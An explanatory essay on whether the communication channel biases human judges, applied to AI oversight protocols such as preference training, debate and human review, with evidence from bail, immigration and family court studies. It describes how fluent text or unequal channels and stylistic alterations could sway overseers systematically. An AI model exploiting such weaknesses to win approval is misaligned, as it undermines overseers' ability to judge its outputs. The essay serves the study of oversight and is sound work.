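# Does the communication channel bias human judges in AI oversight?

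## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and deciding what to do about it. People rate a system's answers, review its code, approve or refuse the actions it proposes, and settle disputes about whether it got something wrong. Often they cannot check the disputed claim themselves, so they must decide whom to believe. They receive the competing claims through a communication channel, such as text on a screen, a synthetic voice, a video call, or a face-to-face conversation with a colleague. Lawyers and psychologists have long studied whether the channel affects whom people believe when the speakers are human. Much less research covers disputes in which one of the speakers is an AI system.

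Suppose an overseer at a payments company asks an AI system whether a change to the company's code is safe to release. Within seconds she has 1,500 words on her screen, in tidy sections, concluding that it is. An engineer disagrees. He joins by video from a train, the picture freezes, words drop out, and in ten minutes he gets through two of his five objections. The overseer can't follow the code well enough to settle the matter, and she approves the release. Would she have done so if the two had swapped routes, with all five objections in a clean memo and the AI system's case coming through a voice that kept cutting out? If not, something besides the merits helped to decide. (That wouldn't yet mean she decided wrongly. The AI system may have been right about the code.)

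### The parts of a channel

A *channel* is the whole route by which a statement reaches a judge. A *judge* is anyone who must decide between claims, such as a judge in court, a juror, or the overseer at the payments company. The overseer's two channels differ in nearly every part except physical presence.

| Part of the channel | The AI system's answer | The engineer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | None | None |
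| Medium | Text | Video with sound |
| Signal quality | Clean | Frozen picture, missing words |
| Speed and length | 1,500 words in seconds | Two objections in ten minutes |
| Chance to question | Typed follow-ups, answered at once | Live questions over a bad line |

*Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) lists eight properties that a communication medium may have or lack. Copresence means that the two parties share the same surroundings, visibility that they can see each other, and audibility that they can hear each other. Cotemporality means that a message arrives about when the sender produces it, simultaneity that both parties can send at once, and sequentiality that the turns stay in order. Reviewability lets the receiver go back over a message, and revisability lets the sender fix it in private before sending. Letters and email offer only reviewability and revisability.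 Face-to-face talk offers the other six, and a video call offers all of those except copresence. So the overseer can reread the AI system's written answer but not the engineer's spoken one, and the engineer has to correct himself in front of her. Clark and Brennan also noted that listeners in a live conversation can read damaging meanings into even a brief delay, which nobody would notice over email.

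Clark and Brennan's scheme needs some updating. They ranked typing as slower than speaking, which is true of people, but an AI system can produce text faster than anyone can talk. *Throughput*, the amount of content a speaker can deliver in a given time, should therefore be a separate item in the scheme, as should signal quality. Clark and Brennan were also writing about partners who want to understand each other, and their list covers how routes differ but doesn't cover whom a judge will believe.

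Experiments usually vary one or two parts of the channel and hold the rest constant. For example, a researcher might add echo to a recording, or show one group a transcript and another group the video. This isolates the effect of those parts, but applying the findings to other parts of the channel requires a separate argument. When court hearings move online, presence, medium, signal quality and ease of questioning can all change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Physical presence may also matter mainly through *social presence*, the sense that one is dealing with a real person who is there, and a good video link might provide some of that.

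### Oversight that rests on a human verdict

An *oversight protocol* is a fixed procedure by which people check or steer an AI system's output. One such protocol, training on human preferences, was central to making language models follow instructions. In the version that Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which response a contractor would prefer, then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Whatever the contractors consistently liked, for good reasons or bad, influenced the score.

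In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that true answers are easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is looking for flaws. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical present-day version. Two copies of one model wrote their arguments at the same time, for three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn to keep human judges' attention. The researchers swapped the order of the arguments so that neither side gained from its position on the page.

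Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, where a single AI system argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. Researchers normally make the assigned answer wrong half the time. According to the review of earlier work in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agree more with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result. But making a consultant argue for wrong answers half the time is a harsh test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops this requirement, which makes the comparison with debate cleaner.

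According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), ordinary human review, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's output, has the same structure as consultancy. The paper's formal guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A bad channel could plausibly make the person's errors more frequent. Review of this kind is also becoming a legal duty in the European Union. *Article 14* of the AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The requirement applies from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It covers at least part of the communication channel, because the interface belongs to that channel.

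Oversight also uses human testimony. When the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, some of the evidence was a survey about model use. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and partly because of the framing of its questions.

Each of these procedures ends in a person's verdict, which becomes a training reward or decides whether the code ships. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Such judges will make mistakes. The contractors in the preference study agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but if the disagreement is random, more ratings will average it out. Systematic errors are harder to correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable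 oversight*, by AISI researchers, discusses them as a weak point for debate, because asking the same question again doesn't help where people are consistently wrong, and a safe protocol has to draw on different questions. A channel effect would be a systematic error, so showing the same polished text and the same frozen video to a hundred more overseers would mostly reproduce the bias.

AI debate research has so far used mostly text, partly by design. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed studying debate with human debaters standing in for AI systems. They worried that "tells" such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to make up a lie could help honest people win for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. Their remedy was to show judges finished transcripts. The drawback appeared in one informal trial, where the layperson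 present misunderstood the question, the honest debater never found out, and the layperson picked the liar. For the next trial, they let a judge ask questions throughout and then showed the transcript to a second set of judges. Two informal trials on theoretical computer science are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate how removing part of a channel to eliminate a bias can also remove something useful.

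### Shift and discrimination

A channel can change a judge in two ways. It can cause a *shift*, a change in how readily the judge believes one side regardless of who is right, or it can change the judge's *discrimination*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. In an example with invented numbers, three judges each hear 100 true claims and 100 false ones.

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Correct out of 200 | d′ |
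|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 60 | 40 | 120 | 0.51 |
| Judge who believes more of both | 75 | 55 | 120 | 0.55 |
| Judge who tells them apart better | 75 | 25 | 150 | 1.35 |

The trusting judge accepts 15 more true claims and 15 more false ones than the starting judge, so the two get the same number right. The last column gives d′, the standard measure of discrimination in signal detection theory. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims the judge believes, F is the share of false claims the judge believes, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A second measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], shows which way the judge leans, and negative values mean a readiness to believe. It is 0 for the starting and discriminating judges and −0.40 for the trusting one.

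An experimenter who tested only true claims would see 75 in both of the lower rows and conclude that the two judges had improved equally. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar case from real research, in which people seemed to get better at spotting false news after an intervention when they had in fact become more likely to call any news false. The paper pools 256,337 judgments of news headlines from 31 experiments to separate people's ability to tell true from false from their tendency to favour one answer. It found that people leaned towards believing headlines they found familiar. The usual explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which someone takes in a message, which people can mistake for a sign that it is true. A channel with clear sound or neat formatting might have the same effect, but this is still a guess, because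 reading headlines in a survey is quite different from listening to a speaker on a bad line.

### When a shift cancels

Whether a shift matters depends on what the judge is comparing. In a *shared channel*, all sides reach the judge by the same route. With *unequal channels*, the sides use different routes, or the same route with different speed, length or quality.

The reward model in preference training illustrates the difference. It assigns each response a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Adding 0.4 to both scores doesn't change this probability, which is why the researchers could set the scale's zero point anywhere. Adding 0.4 to A's score alone turns an even contest into roughly 60–40 in A's favor. If human judges behave at all like this, the effect of a fluent medium that makes everyone more believable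 will cancel out in a debate between two AI systems writing in the same window, but not when the AI system has the fluent medium and the engineer doesn't.

When a judge hears only one speaker, no opponent offsets a boost in that speaker's credibility. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, illustrate the point with guitar recordings, some from original amplifiers and some from a digital simulation. A listener who hears one recording at a time can lean towards answering "original", but one who hears a recording of each kind and must say which is which cannot, because calling one "original" means calling the other "simulation". In human review and consultancy, the judge likewise measures a single speaker against a private threshold, so anything that makes the speaker more believable raises the acceptance rate.

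Even when both speakers use the same channel, its effects on the judge probably do not cancel completely. Someone comparing two recordings may favour whichever comes first, which Düvel and Kopiez call position bias. A limit that applies to everyone can also hurt one side more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI model did the judging, limits of up to 150 words stopped the players from exploiting the judge but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in depth. Equal limits may therefore favour a false account when the true one is subtler. If the line is so poor that the judge can follow neither speaker, discrimination falls, and comparing the speakers does not restore it.

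In preference training, the contractor reads both responses on the same screen, but the channels can still be unequal simply because one response may be three times as long as the other.

### Ratings, verdicts and correctness

Studies of channels measure different things that are easy to confuse. In some, people rate the speaker, often for *credibility*, meaning how believable they find the speaker whether or not the statement is true. Others record the verdict. Researchers can also measure whether the verdict was correct, but only where they know the right answer.

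The channel can change the overseer's rating of the engineer without changing her verdict. If the video link drops, she might find him muddled and unconvincing but still block the release, because a bad release would do far more harm than a delay. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar distinction in the preference study. They used contractors' preferences as the main measure and tested truthfulness separately, by counting made-up information and by using a set of questions designed for the purpose.

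*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for separating the verdict from its correctness. Liu and colleagues had AI systems debate detective stories with known culprits, then altered one side's style of argument, for instance by adding jargon or length, without changing the story's evidence. The altered side accused the real culprit half the time and an innocent suspect the other half. Verdicts moved towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, though the study kept only dialogues that had swayed at least one AI judge beforehand. Because the alterations helped truth and falsehood equally often, gains and losses in accuracy would tend to offset each other, and a study that reported only overall accuracy could have missed the effect. Court records, by contrast, contain many verdicts but seldom any independent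 record of who was right, so they can show that a channel changed decisions but not whether the decisions got better or worse.

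## Court records: outcomes of remote and in-person hearings

Courts held hearings by video long before the COVID-19 pandemic. An Illinois court held bail hearings by videophone in 1972, and a review by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that federal, state and immigration courts in the United States have all long used video for some proceedings. Their records cover real decisions by professional judges, often with someone's freedom at stake. But the courts in these studies did not randomly assign people to video or in-person hearings, and the two groups often differed in other ways. How much researchers can learn from the records about the channel's effect depends mostly on how well they accounted for those differences.

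### Bail in Cook County

On 1 June 1999, Cook County, Illinois, moved most of Chicago's felony bail hearings to closed-circuit television. (Bail is the money a defendant must put up to stay free until trial.) The defendant appeared from a basement room near the holding pens, while the judge, prosecutor and public defender stayed in the courtroom. Hearings for homicide and serious sexual assault remained in person. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) analysed 645,117 felony bond decisions from 1991 to 2007 to see how bail amounts changed.

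They averaged bail for each month, adjusted it for inflation, and fitted a trend that could break in June 1999. In its simplest form the model is:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃(t × D_t) + ε_t

Y_t is average bail in month t, with months counted from the change, and D_t is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The sudden jump is β₂, the change in slope is β₃, and ε_t is the residual. The offences that moved to television needed a curved trend, so their model adds terms in t² and t³, but β₂ is still the jump. Bail for these offences jumped by $20,958, or 51%. It also jumped for each of the six offences that the researchers examined separately, by between 58% for armed robbery and 90% for residential burglary. For the offences that kept live hearings, bail rose by 13%, which was not statistically significant.

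The live offences serve as the unaffected group in a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which sets the change over time in one group against the change in another:

effect = (video after − video before) − (live after − live before)

With these figures, the effect is 51 − 13 = 38 percentage points. Diamond and colleagues tested the two groups separately and did not do this subtraction. The method assumes that bail for the two groups would have moved in parallel if the county had not installed the cameras. On that assumption, the subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised bail for everyone, such as the county's judges becoming tougher. The fitted trends account for slow drifts, and the researchers saw no seasonal pattern. They also checked whether judges had started setting very high bail for people they would previously have refused bail. The share of refusals dropped by only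 about 1% at the changeover, far too little to explain the rise.

The live group is a weak comparison because it made up less than 3% of the cases and its average bail was around $430,000, at least ten times the average for the rest. With so few cases, the estimated 13% rise is imprecise. Based on the published standard error, the true change could plausibly have been anything from a 5% fall to a 31% rise. Even a 31% rise is well short of 51%, so a general rise in bail probably doesn't explain the whole jump. But a crackdown on burglary and robbery that didn't affect murder cases would produce the same pattern as an effect of television.

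Hatton (2020) notes in *Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions* that the analysis also did not account for defendants' criminal histories or missed court dates, both of which can affect bail. This would be a bigger concern if bail had risen gradually over several years. These factors could explain the sudden jump only if defendants' records had become much worse around the time video hearings began.

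Even if the new procedure did raise bail, it is hard to say which part of it was responsible. The picture was black and white, it sometimes flickered, and the contrast was so poor that dark-skinned defendants were especially hard to see. To watch the judge, the defendant had to look at a monitor instead of the camera, so he could seem to be avoiding eye contact. His public defender was in another room, had never met him, and worked from a chart that an investigator had filled in after a few seconds' conversation at the holding pen. If the prosecutor got his record wrong, the defendant couldn't lean over and tell his lawyer.

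The hearings averaged about 30 seconds. Some of this hurry probably began in late 1998, when the county moved all bail hearings from branch courts around Chicago to one building. A public defender in a branch court had handled a dozen or more bail cases a day, while the central court heard 100 to 150. The move came about half a year too early to explain a jump in June, but it meant that when televised hearings began, nobody in the court had time to make up for their faults.

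An experiment by Douglas Colbert, Ray Paternoster and Shawn Bushway, which Diamond and colleagues discuss, suggests that the loss of legal help matters by itself. All the defendants attended their bail reviews by two-way video, and the researchers picked some at random to have a lawyer in the courtroom. Those defendants were more likely to get their bail reduced or to go free on a promise to return. The medium was the same for everyone, so it can't account for the difference. (The lawyers had also gathered information beforehand, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of that information from the value of having an advocate at all.)

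Cook County returned to live hearings in December 2008, days after Diamond and colleagues shared their preliminary results with the lawyers in a class action against the system. One of the researchers, Locke Bowman, had brought the suit. The data stop at the end of 2007, so they don't show whether bail fell after the return to live hearings. A fall of about a third would have undone the earlier jump and been strong further evidence.

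The Cook County defendant was in much the same position as an engineer who has to object to an AI system's answer over a failing video call. He had very little time and a worse channel than his opponent, whose case reached the judge intact. The bail records make it fairly likely that these conditions together can shift decisions by a large amount. They are much weaker evidence about a clear video link in an unhurried review, and Diamond and colleagues note that they can't tell which feature, or combination of features, caused the harm.

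### Asylum and deportation hearings

Asylum cases seem more likely to show an effect on credibility, because they often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant's story. In 2008 Frank and Edward Walsh studied asylum decisions from 2004 and 2005. According to Diamond and colleagues' summary, people who appeared in person were nearly twice as likely to be granted asylum as those who appeared by video. However, the great majority of hearings were in person, and it isn't clear how the courts selected cases for video.

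The selection could matter a great deal because outcomes differ widely between American immigration courts. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that one group of asylum applicants was 12 times more likely to succeed in San Francisco than in Atlanta, after statistical adjustment. In most of the courts it examined, the judge most likely to grant asylum was at least four times more likely to do so than the least likely judge.

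A raw comparison of video and in-person hearings can mislead if courts differ in both how often they grant applications and how often they use video. In a hypothetical example, two courts each hear 1,000 cases, and the channel doesn't affect the judges' decisions. The lenient court grants 50% of applications and hears 10% of its cases by video. The strict court grants 10% and hears 50% by video. Across both courts, 500 of the 1,400 people who appear in person win (36%), compared with 100 of the 600 who appear by video (17%). People who appear in person win more than twice as often only because a larger share of their cases are in the lenient court.

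Eagly (2015) made a more careful comparison in *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*. She used the immigration courts' own database to study 153,835 deportation cases decided in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years. All involved adults who were detained throughout, and about a quarter were heard by video. The format usually depended on where the detention centre was and whether the assigned courtroom had the equipment, and within a court the clerks assigned cases to judges in random rotation. Judges did not review cases first and send the weak ones to video. Once a case had started on video, it nearly always stayed there. Over six years, judges granted an average of only 102 in-person hearings a year to detained people who would otherwise have appeared by video.

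Some courts used video for almost every hearing and others hardly used it, so Eagly repeated the analysis in eight courts that used both formats heavily. In the table, "relief" means permission to stay in the country. "Voluntary departure" means leaving without a removal order, which avoids some legal bars to returning.

| | All courts, in person | All courts, video | Eight courts, in person | Eight courts, video |
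|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a lawyer | 18% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| Applied for relief | 10% | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Applied only for voluntary departure | 25% | 24% | 25% | 19% |
| Relief granted, among those who applied | 40% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Ordered removed | 80% | 83% | 83% | 88% |

People on video were removed more often, yet across all courts the judges granted relief to the same share of applicants. The explanation is that a judge can grant relief only to someone who applies for it:

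share winning relief = share applying × share of applications granted

In person, about 40 people in every 1,000 apply to stay and are granted it (0.10 × 0.40). By video, about 28 are (0.07 × 0.40). So 12 fewer people in every 1,000 are allowed to stay, even though judges grant the same share of applications. In the eight courts, the same calculation gives about 35 people in person and 20 by video. If the judges there had granted video applications at the in-person rate, the video figure would have been 22, so most of that gap also comes from fewer people applying.

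After Eagly adjusted for the judge, the type of charge, nationality, the year and whether the person had a lawyer, the difference between 44% and 39% was no longer statistically significant. The difference in applications remained, with predicted rates of 8.6% in person and 4.5% by video.

### What the screen did to the people on it

Eagly visited courts and detention centres and interviewed judges and lawyers to find out why someone facing deportation would not ask to stay. One judge suspected that detainees didn't always understand what was going on, because to them a judge on screen is "a big, disembodied head on the television". Eagly's other explanations are that people saw the video hearing as unfair, that the technology made claims harder to argue, and that communication with everyone else in the courtroom was worse. A summary of her study on the University of Oxford law faculty's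 blog (2015) adds that judges can find it awkward to explain a person's rights over a screen, and that detention centres kept the public out, so relatives couldn't be in the room to lend support.

People on video were also less likely to find a lawyer. When judges postponed hearings so that people could look for one, 29% of those on video succeeded, against 36% of those appearing in person. This probably lowers the number of applications from people on video, since Eagly and Steven Shafer found in related work that 86% of people who seek relief have a lawyer. People removed after a video case also appealed less often, 3.3% of the time against 4.3% after an in-person case, so a mistake by the judge was less likely to be reviewed.

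Some people also stopped objecting to video hearings. Requests to hold a hearing in person instead of by video fell from 1,227 in 2010 to 289 in 2012. Most of the lawyers Eagly interviewed had never made such a request or had given up after a refusal.

This could happen in AI oversight without anyone noticing. An engineer who expects a bad line and an impatient listener may drop his weaker objections, or not join the call at all. Anyone checking the overseer's log would see that she treated every objection she heard fairly, and the bad release would still go out. An AI system is less likely to give up because the procedure feels pointless, so the objections lost would mainly be those from the human side. The size of the immigration effect doesn't carry over, because detained people facing deportation, often without a lawyer, have far less support than an employee with an objection to file.

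### Whether judges believed people on video less

Eagly's interviews fit her finding that judges were no harsher about the applications they did receive. Some lawyers told her they hated video or that it dehumanised their clients, but most couldn't point to a claim they had lost because of it. She suggests this is because judges often decided cases on legal grounds or printed evidence, and because they have been trained since 2006 to put less weight on body language and more on whether testimony is consistent. A poor picture matters less to someone who isn't relying on the speaker's face. An overseer who can check test results and logs may be similarly protected, though much of the difficulty in AI oversight arises where such evidence is lacking.

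Equal grant rates don't prove equal treatment, however. Eagly herself points out that if fewer people on video apply, those who do may have stronger claims, which ought to succeed more often. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 100 people apply in person, 40 of them with strong claims, and the judge grants exactly those 40. Video mostly discourages people with weak claims, so 70 people apply by video, 38 of them with strong claims. A judge who treated both groups the same would grant 54% of the video applications. If she grants 40%, the rates match, but she has turned down at least 10 strong claims. Conversely, if people on video prepare worse applications because they have no lawyer, a 40% grant rate might mean that the judge is making allowances for them.

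Adjusting for legal representation helps with this, and it makes sense for comparing how a judge sees two otherwise similar cases. But it is a mistake when estimating how much harm video does overall, because failing to find a lawyer may be part of that harm. The unadjusted and adjusted results for the eight courts therefore measure different things, and neither shows what the judges thought of the people appearing before them.

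An average can also hide judges who react in opposite ways. Eagly cites research on US disability benefit hearings in which some judges approved fewer claims by video and others approved more. A video hearing could therefore help or hurt a claimant depending on her judge, even if these differences cancelled out in the national figures.

Thorley and Mitts (2019), in *Trial by skype*, rebuilt Eagly's dataset and repeated her analysis, then applied her methods to a newer and larger set of removal cases. Finally, they changed how they cleaned and analysed the data, paying more attention to the assumptions needed to conclude that video caused the difference. The effects differed in size from Eagly's, but overall the replications supported her conclusion that people on video do worse, both procedurally and in the final result. This makes it unlikely that her findings were due only to the two years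 of data she used or to her coding choices. The replications don't show that judges were harsher, because people who never apply for relief also do badly in the final result.

The most direct evidence about perception comes from immigration judges who told US government auditors that they had changed a credibility finding after seeing someone on video and then meeting them in the courtroom. The channel apparently affected what those judges believed, but a second hearing also gives a judge more time and more testimony. A few recollections also don't show how often this happens or which impression was correct. The accounts are compatible with Eagly's equal grant rates if such changes of mind are rare, or if some favour the applicant and others don't. Only about a hundred detained people a year moved from video to the courtroom at their own request, so the judges she studied had few chances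 to discover that meeting someone in person would have changed their impression.

### Hearings during the pandemic

In 2020 whole courts switched to remote hearings at once, often with better equipment than Cook County had in 1999. This gave researchers many more remote hearings to study.

*Propensity score matching* is one way to compare remote and in-person hearings fairly. Researchers use the recorded features x of each hearing to estimate the probability e(x) = P(remote | x) that a hearing with those features would be remote. They then pair each remote hearing with an in-person hearing that had nearly the same probability, and compare the outcomes.

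Suppose short hearings for defendants in custody have a 70% chance of being remote and long contested hearings have a 10% chance. A raw comparison of remote and in-person hearings would mostly compare short hearings with long ones. Matching pairs a remote hearing that has a score of 70% with an in-person hearing that was equally likely to be remote.

Matching balances only the features in the records. If judges tended to keep vulnerable defendants in the courtroom, or sent the simplest disputes to video, and nobody recorded why, the paired hearings would still differ. Working practices can also change during a pandemic, so a hearing from its first weeks and one from two years later may be a poor match even when their scores agree. If well-matched pairs did have similar outcomes, that would be evidence against the idea that remote hearings always make courts harsher. The Cook County result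 could still hold, because a 30-second hearing over a flickering monitor is an unusually bad remote hearing.

California's results went in the opposite direction from Cook County's. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Pandemic Policymaking and Changed Outcomes in Criminal Courts* found that overall conviction rates in 2020 fell under remote hearing policies. Misdemeanour convictions fell most among Black people, and felony convictions fell most among white people. These comparisons are based on the policy in force, not on how each defendant appeared. Some counties made remote hearings the default, while in others people had to ask for one. Delay may also explain at least part of the fall. The report looked at outcomes within six months of arrest, so if courts with remote policies were also slower, they would show fewer convictions even if they eventually convicted just as many people.

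### Traffic tickets in Arkansas

The newest of these studies comes closest to asking about unequal channels. Hemrajani and Hobert (2026), in *Judging at a Distance*, used the cases that three courthouses in Pulaski County, Arkansas, heard in 2020 to see how virtual hearings affected traffic tickets. Courts were less likely to dismiss charges when the hearing was by video. Using a difference-in-differences design, Hemrajani and Hobert also found that this disadvantage was smaller when the litigants used the same technology. (The journal published a correction to *Judging at a Distance* in April 2026, so anyone who needs exact figures should use the corrected version.)

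Hemrajani and Hobert (2024) sat in on a traffic court session in Little Rock, in the same county, for *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*. The typical first hearing lasted about a minute, and drivers had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting a charge dismissed at that stage. With so little time, a judge may have to rely on a quick impression of the driver, so one would expect the channel to matter most in these hearings. The stakes are low, though, because a driver whose charge survives the first hearing can still contest it at a trial, where the judge hears evidence for an hour or two.

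The earlier study also found that the chance of dismissal at a first hearing fell from around 30% at the start of a court session to under 18% at the end, perhaps because the judges were tired. If a court scheduled its video cases later in the session, this drop could easily look like an effect of video in the later study.

Timing causes a similar problem. In August 2020 the City of Little Rock (2020) announced that its traffic court would not reopen for in-person hearings until October at the earliest. When a court switches over completely like this, its remote and in-person hearings take place in different months of the pandemic. Police may have been stopping different drivers, and judges may have been more lenient to people who had lost their jobs. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of such changes if they affected both groups of cases equally. That is a stronger assumption than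 usual for 2020, because each court was improvising its own arrangements.

City of Little Rock's *Virtual Traffic Court to Begin Immediately* illustrates how litigants' technology could be unequal. Defendants could join by video or by phone, so a judge might see one driver's face and only hear the next driver's voice. If judges reacted badly to the screen itself, giving everyone the same kind of screen shouldn't help much. The smaller gap therefore suggests that differences in litigants' technology caused part of the disadvantage, but it doesn't show how those differences hurt litigants. A driver with a poor connection might make a worse impression on the judge, or might fail to explain himself in the minute he had.

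The result also doesn't transfer directly to a dispute between an engineer and an AI system. Each driver in traffic court contests a separate ticket, which a police officer's evidence normally supports, and drivers don't argue against one another. Giving all drivers the same technology makes their cases more alike, but it doesn't put the driver and the officer on the same channel. The Arkansas comparison among litigants therefore doesn't test the effect of giving two opponents the same channel.

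### Why perception is hard to isolate

All these records document finished decisions, which can depend on who was selected to appear on screen, whether they said more or less than they would have in the room, whether a lawyer attended, and what impression the judge then formed. The Cook County files contained the date of each hearing, the charge and the amount of bail. A judge who distrusted the defendant because of the flickering picture could have set the same bail as one who had no such doubts but heard nothing useful from the defence.

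The files also don't show whether the higher bail was a mistake. Bail decisions are unusual because they can be partly checked later, by whether the defendant returns for trial. If researchers could link bail decisions to missed court dates, they could test whether video had made judges stricter overall or worse at distinguishing defendants who would return from those who wouldn't. Even that test would be incomplete, because nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in jail would have come back. Asylum claims, by contrast, usually have no later event that shows whether the story was true.

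AI oversight has an advantage here. An overseer can write down how credible she finds each side before she decides, and in at least some cases somebody can later run the code and see who was right.

Random assignment, as in a study in Utah, prevents selection bias in who appears by video. But it doesn't fully separate video's effect on the judge's perception from its effect on the speaker's conduct, because people may say less by video than they would in person. To measure the effect on perception alone, a researcher has to keep the testimony the same and change only how it reaches the judge.

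## Randomised comparisons of in-person, video and telephone presentation

Random assignment balances even unrecorded features of cases, on average, because a coin toss can't depend on whether a defendant is vulnerable or has a weak case. If enough cases are assigned to each channel, a gap in outcomes too large to be due to chance must come from the channel or from something the channel causes.

Trials in real institutions mostly assign speakers at random to appear in person or by video, so their results include any effect of the channel on what speakers say and whether they turn up. Laboratory experiments mostly present the same statement to audiences randomly assigned to different channels. The two kinds of study can therefore produce different results without either being wrong.

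### Family hearings in Salt Lake County

*Litigant Empowerment Through Choice?* (LaGratta, Danser and Greiner, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Utah's Third District Court. The trial covers divorce and custody cases, mostly between people without lawyers. Court clerks scheduled each case for an in-person day or a remote day according to its case number, which neither the parties nor the staff could manipulate. All four commissioners who hear the court's family cases took part, according to the State Justice Institute's *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Proceedings in Family Law Matters* (2023).

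At the halfway point, the format had made little difference to how long cases took. It had not affected attendance either. The people who had brought the cases missed about 30% of hearings in both groups, and those responding missed 37% or 38%. But about 84% of those who appeared in person said the court had treated them fairly, compared with 65% of those who appeared remotely.

With about 60 replies from each group, the 95% margin of error on that 19-point gap is roughly 15 points either way. Only about a fifth of litigants answered. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable but not the people who chose to reply, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. People who came to court answered on a tablet at the back of the courtroom, while most of the others got an email afterwards. This difference could also affect the gap, because people may be more polite about a court while they are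 still in it.

The remote litigants' comments do suggest problems. One said the connection had frozen several times. Another had waited on the line for more than an hour and a half without knowing what was going on. A third complained that the commissioner asked questions without indicating who should answer, then reacted as if the person who answered had spoken out of turn. Video calls are supposed to allow orderly turn-taking, as conversations in a room do, but here it seems to have broken down.

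None of this shows whether the commissioners decided differently. The published measures don't include what each side got or whom the commissioners believed, and a custody case often has no clear winner. The closest measure is how soon someone came back to ask the court to change or enforce its order. A parent who never got to explain her side might well return sooner, but so might one who had found a job in another city. According to *How hearing mediums impact family law cases*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), the trial ended in 2025 and the researchers were still analysing the data. Its figures are the ones from the halfway point.

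Better equipment, rooms and support might narrow the gap in how people feel. In *Remote Witnesses*, Martschuk, Tait and colleagues (2024) had every witness in a mock trial testify by video link. They randomly varied the quality of the equipment and the room, and how much information and support the witness received. Witnesses with good equipment in a well-designed room felt more respected, and those with more support felt better able to have their say. The experiment again measured the speaker's experience, so it doesn't show whether anyone found these witnesses more believable.

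### Job interviews and medical consultations

Two other kinds of field trial recorded judgments about the person on the screen. Chapman and Rowe (2001), in *The impact of videoconference technology, interview structure, and interviewer gender*, randomly assigned 92 real job applicants, 48 to an in-person interview and 44 to an interview over a desktop video system. Interviewers rated the video applicants higher. They may have concentrated harder on what applicants said because they had less to look at, or applicants may have felt less outranked when they weren't sitting across a desk. Both explanations come from informal observation, and the trial didn't test them.

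In laboratory studies of mock job interviews, by contrast, people judged applicants less favourably over video. In *A comparative assessment of videoconference and face-to-face employment interviews* (Sears, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), MBA students played applicant and interviewer. The interviewers found video applicants less likeable than in-person applicants and recommended them less often, but thought them equally competent. In *The Effects of Video Interviews on Perceptions of Applicant Quality*, 50 people sat in the room during a mock interview and another 50 watched the same interviews from a different room, on what they believed was a live feed. The second group rated the applicant lower on every measure, including intellect.

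That last experiment changes only the audience's view, so the applicant can't have performed worse for the people watching the feed. Perhaps a screen makes a person look slightly worse to an onlooker, but an interviewer talking to the applicant can make up for this by asking better questions. This would reconcile the results, but differences in equipment or applicants could too. It would also matter for oversight, because some overseers question the engineer live and others only watch a recording.

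In medicine, two randomised trials from 2000 and 2006 compared real consultations by video and in person. The doctors' decisions were equivalent in one trial and identical in the other. In a related laboratory study, doctors chose between a painful treatment that worked better and a painless one that worked less well. If video made patients seem less human, the doctors should have chosen the painful treatment more often for patients on screen, but they didn't. These results suggest that a decent video link does little to bias professionals who are collecting facts. But doctors don't usually suspect patients of making up their symptoms, or hear someone else argue for the opposite diagnosis.

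### Child witnesses

The largest experiments on belief come from research on whether children should have to testify in front of the accused. In *Face-to-Face Confrontation* (Goodman, Tobey and colleagues, 1998), 186 children aged five to nine took part in a play session with a man they didn't know. About two weeks later, each child testified about the session in a city courtroom, either in open court or over closed-circuit television, before mock jurors from the local community.

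Testifying by closed-circuit television made the younger children less suggestible, meaning less likely to go along with misleading questions. Yet jurors found the children on screen less credible. The Scottish Government's review of this research, *Pre-recorded evidence and juror decision-making*, reports that jurors also tended to see these children as more consistent. The channel shifted jurors against the speaker without measurably changing their ability to tell accurate from inaccurate testimony.

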